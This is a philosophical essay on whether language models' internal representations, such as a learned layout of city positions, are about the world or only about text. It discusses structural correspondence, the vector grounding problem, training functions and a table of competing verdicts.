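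Yetman argues mainly against people who think language models just look up stored answers. Yetman cites Patel and Pavlick (2022), who showed a model 60 colour names paired with numerical colour codes and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When the researchers rotated all the codes, which changed the pairs but kept the relations among the colours, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairs randomly, it was only 13%. A stored list of pairs cannot explain this, so the model must have used the structure of the colours. But the structure of colour *words* might have been enough, and Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text.

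### Cities or patterns of text?

Williams agrees with supporters of structural correspondence that a correspondence can give a state content, but only if the system exploits it. In a neural network, later layers would have to respond to relations within the layout, and the model would have to perform better because those relations match the map.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provide some evidence of sensitivity. They found that a language model gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to its activations. When they added the same numbers in other contexts, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu", though the addition had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that some language models use a relation between countries and capitals, but it isn't evidence that they use distances between cities. Mallory points out in *Representation in LLMs* that a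 medium can vary along more dimensions than the operations on it respond to, so later layers might ignore the direction that varies with latitude.

Even if later layers use the layout, its match with the world might not be what makes the model successful. Williams says that distances between patterns in a frog's brain could happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. For the city layout, a more plausible possibility than coincidence is that it matches the map only because it matches patterns in text that themselves match the map.

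Some patterns in text clearly don't match the map. Writers presumably mention London with New York far more often than with Calais, although Calais is only about 150 kilometres from London and New York is more than 5,500. A layout based on how often names occur together would put London closer to New York than to Calais. But other patterns must match the map fairly well, or no model could have learned the map from text. If we can choose a pattern after seeing the layout, we can always find one that fits, as Newman's theorem implies. Anyone who thinks the layout is about text should therefore say in advance which pattern it is about.

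Williams proposes an experiment for cases where relations in the world differ from word patterns in the text. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust the activations at one layer to match the real relations more closely, then adjust them to match the word patterns, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Chen and colleagues tested only the match with the real map.

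To run this experiment, we also have to decide what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to answer questions about geography, but not if its task is to predict what people write. Williams follows Shea in identifying the task by the process that shaped the system, which for a language model is its training. Training a model to predict text rewards likely words whether or not they are true. Chen and colleagues scored their two models on true answers, but both models had only this kind of training, so Williams thinks the study should have measured how probable the answers were.

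A text predictor may contain states that represent things other than text, just as a travel writer may produce sentences by consulting a map of a city. Williams similarly suggests that a model imitating someone with a poor knowledge of geography might start from a representation of the true capital and then alter its answer. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate writing that their makers have constructed, rather than directly representing the world. This claim is about whole models, and it could be true even if one part of a model represents where cities are.

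On the structural view, then, the layout could be about cities even in a model trained only on text. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show whether it is.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière approach the same question through causes and functions. Their "vector grounding problem" is whether the vectors in a language model (its lists of activations) can be about anything outside language, independently of how people interpret them. They named it after Stevan Harnad's 1990 symbol grounding problem. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each definition would lead only to more characters the learner didn't understand.

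Researchers use "grounding" in several senses, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. Applied to "Paris", they are:

- Referential grounding connects the representation to the city itself.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of sights, sounds and movements, such as the view from a bridge over the Seine.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "capital" and "France".
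- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure they mean the same Paris.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, such as a database entry giving the city's population.

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. An image of the Seine is another representation, so we would still have to explain what makes it about the Seine. Relations among words don't help either, because countless sets of words could each be internally consistent, and something else has to connect one set to our world. Conversations and databases depend on words or records that already mean something. The exceptions may be words like "and", which might get their meaning entirely from their relations to other expressions.

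Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem is still unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the point of showing that a model has referential grounding if this is not evidence that the model understands language. One answer is that referential grounding would settle whether the layout can be wrong about where Paris is. We can ask the same question about a map without assuming that the map understands anything.

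*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of the argument, gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must have suitable causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

### Knowing a city only from reading

The first condition seems difficult for a model trained only on text, because the causal chain from Paris to the layout runs through writers. But people often depend on such chains too. Most have never been near enriched uranium, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, but they can think about it. Ann might know Samarkand only from books and believe it is on the coast. Her false belief is still about Samarkand, because her books were about that city. She might have read just as much about Atlantis, but those stories don't come from a real island.

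Relying on text therefore doesn't always prevent reference. Someone could object that Ann has seen other cities and knows what it is like to walk north, so her idea of Samarkand is built from things she has encountered, while the model has encountered only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond with a thought experiment about implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to continue these recordings would have a lot of sensory information, but like the model, it would never have interacted with the world. They conclude that the recordings would contain more information about the world than text does, but that the difference is one of degree.

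This is a good answer to the claim that a system must have its own senses before it can represent anything, but it doesn't show that the model's idea of a city is anything like Ann's. The two may also differ in their intentions. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Ann intends this when she says "Samarkand", but it is doubtful that Llama 2 intends anything. If reference passes from one user to the next only through such intentions, the model's place in the chain is not enough for it to refer to the city. A functional theory avoids this problem because it explains the content of internal states without intentions, but then function alone has to determine that content.

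Williams also points out that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This difficulty matters less for the city layout, because Paris is at 49° north wherever and whenever somebody writes about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that if representing is just carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But on Dretske's definition information cannot be false, so the possibility of error has to come from the second condition.

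### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next word or word fragment, from any ultimate functions this serves. They think a common form of further training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can give a model the ultimate function of producing true statements. In this training, people rank several answers to the same prompt by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second network to predict these rankings, then use its scores to adjust the language model. If the model later wrongly places Samarkand on the coast, it has failed to do something its training rewarded.

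This argument has two weak points when we apply it to the city layout. The first is that raters reward what they believe to be true. Many people would guess that Rome is further south than New York, but it is slightly further north. Raters who shared this belief and didn't check it would reward the wrong answer. Defenders can reasonably reply that raters' approval is a means of selecting true answers, just as a frog's response to light is a means of responding to objects. The second weak point is that we call approval the means and truth the goal partly because the developers wanted true answers, so the critic of traces could say that human minds are supplying the content after all.

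The other weak point is that text prediction produced the layout before this further training began. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states that help a model give true answers persist *because* they carry useful information. But if the raters saw few questions about geography, the layout might persist only because nothing changed it.

They are more tentative about models without such training. A prompt that contains several correct examples may set a temporary standard of truth, as when Patel and Pavlick showed a model colours and their codes. Text prediction alone may also be enough in a restricted domain such as Othello, where keeping track of the board is a good way to predict legal moves. The case for cities is weaker because books and websites contain fiction and many mistakes, while legal Othello games never break the rules. Still, keeping track of where places are might help a model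 predict many sentences about trains, weather and time zones.

The layout may also be about something that doesn't match a familiar human concept, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest about language models in general. Even "latitude" could be the wrong label, because northern cities differ from southern ones in climate as well as position. Quito is almost on the equator but cool because of its altitude, so researchers could check whether the positions of cities like it in the layout match their latitude or their temperature.

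### Images, robots and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pictures would not solve the problem. They discuss CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP can learn to connect "Paris" with pictures of the Eiffel Tower, which gives it a little sensorimotor grounding. But its training rewards it for matching pictures with captions, whether or not the captions are true.

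Connecting a language model to a robot isn't enough to make its features about the world either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which other components carry out. Nobody trained the language model itself on whether the robot succeeded. By contrast, Hill and colleagues (2020) trained a program that explored a virtual room and received labels such as "This is a dax" for the objects it looked at. It then received rewards for following instructions such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière think this program clearly meets their conditions, at least for objects in its virtual world. In 2026 they added that newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and movements together. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

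Suppose, similarly, that a company trains a delivery system by rewarding it whenever a parcel arrives, and the system uses an internal layout of cities to plan its routes. If the layout puts Rome in the wrong place, parcels fail to arrive, whatever anyone believes about Rome. This would remove the doubt about raters. But if the system can look up an online map, it might stop relying on its internal layout, and its success would then be no evidence of what the layout represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content: the language model, a planning component or the whole process over time.

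### Useful but neither right nor wrong

Someone who extended Werning's view of memory traces to networks could accept that the layout has the right causes and helps the model to name countries, but deny that it is accurate or inaccurate. The layout would be material for the answer, and only the answer would be true or false. On this view, Chen and colleagues made the state less useful when they pushed a city's activations away from the correct point, but they didn't make it false, just as bending a key can stop it from opening a lock without making the key false.

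The comparison with the key works less well if the pushes have systematic effects. A bent key fails to open the lock. But if pushing the activations for Paris towards the point for Tokyo made a model name Japan, give Japanese time and recommend Japanese trains, the simplest explanation would be that the altered state misplaces Paris. A network that corrected its own layout would be even better evidence. In the earlier example, the model might start at the French point when it reads "Paris", then move to the Texan one when it reads "Texas". This could be a simple response to a new word. But if the network compared the old point with the new information and adjusted it to remove the mismatch, it would be treating the layout as something that can be wrong.

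The table sets out the four verdicts and what could change them.

| View | Verdict on the city layout | Finding that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Critic of traces: content comes from a reader | It is about nothing until a person interprets it | A network uses and corrects its layout without a person interpreting any step (though a critic who thinks no causal process amounts to aboutness would not accept this) |
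| Structural correspondence | It is about cities if the model exploits its match with their positions, which nobody has yet shown | Improving the match with a text pattern chosen in advance helps the model more than improving the match with the map |
| Causes and functions | It is probably about cities if training kept it because it helped to produce true answers about places, and less clearly so after text prediction alone | The layout persists just as well when further training rewards false answers about places |
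| No content | It is useful but neither accurate nor inaccurate | The network detects that the layout has misplaced a city and corrects it before answering |
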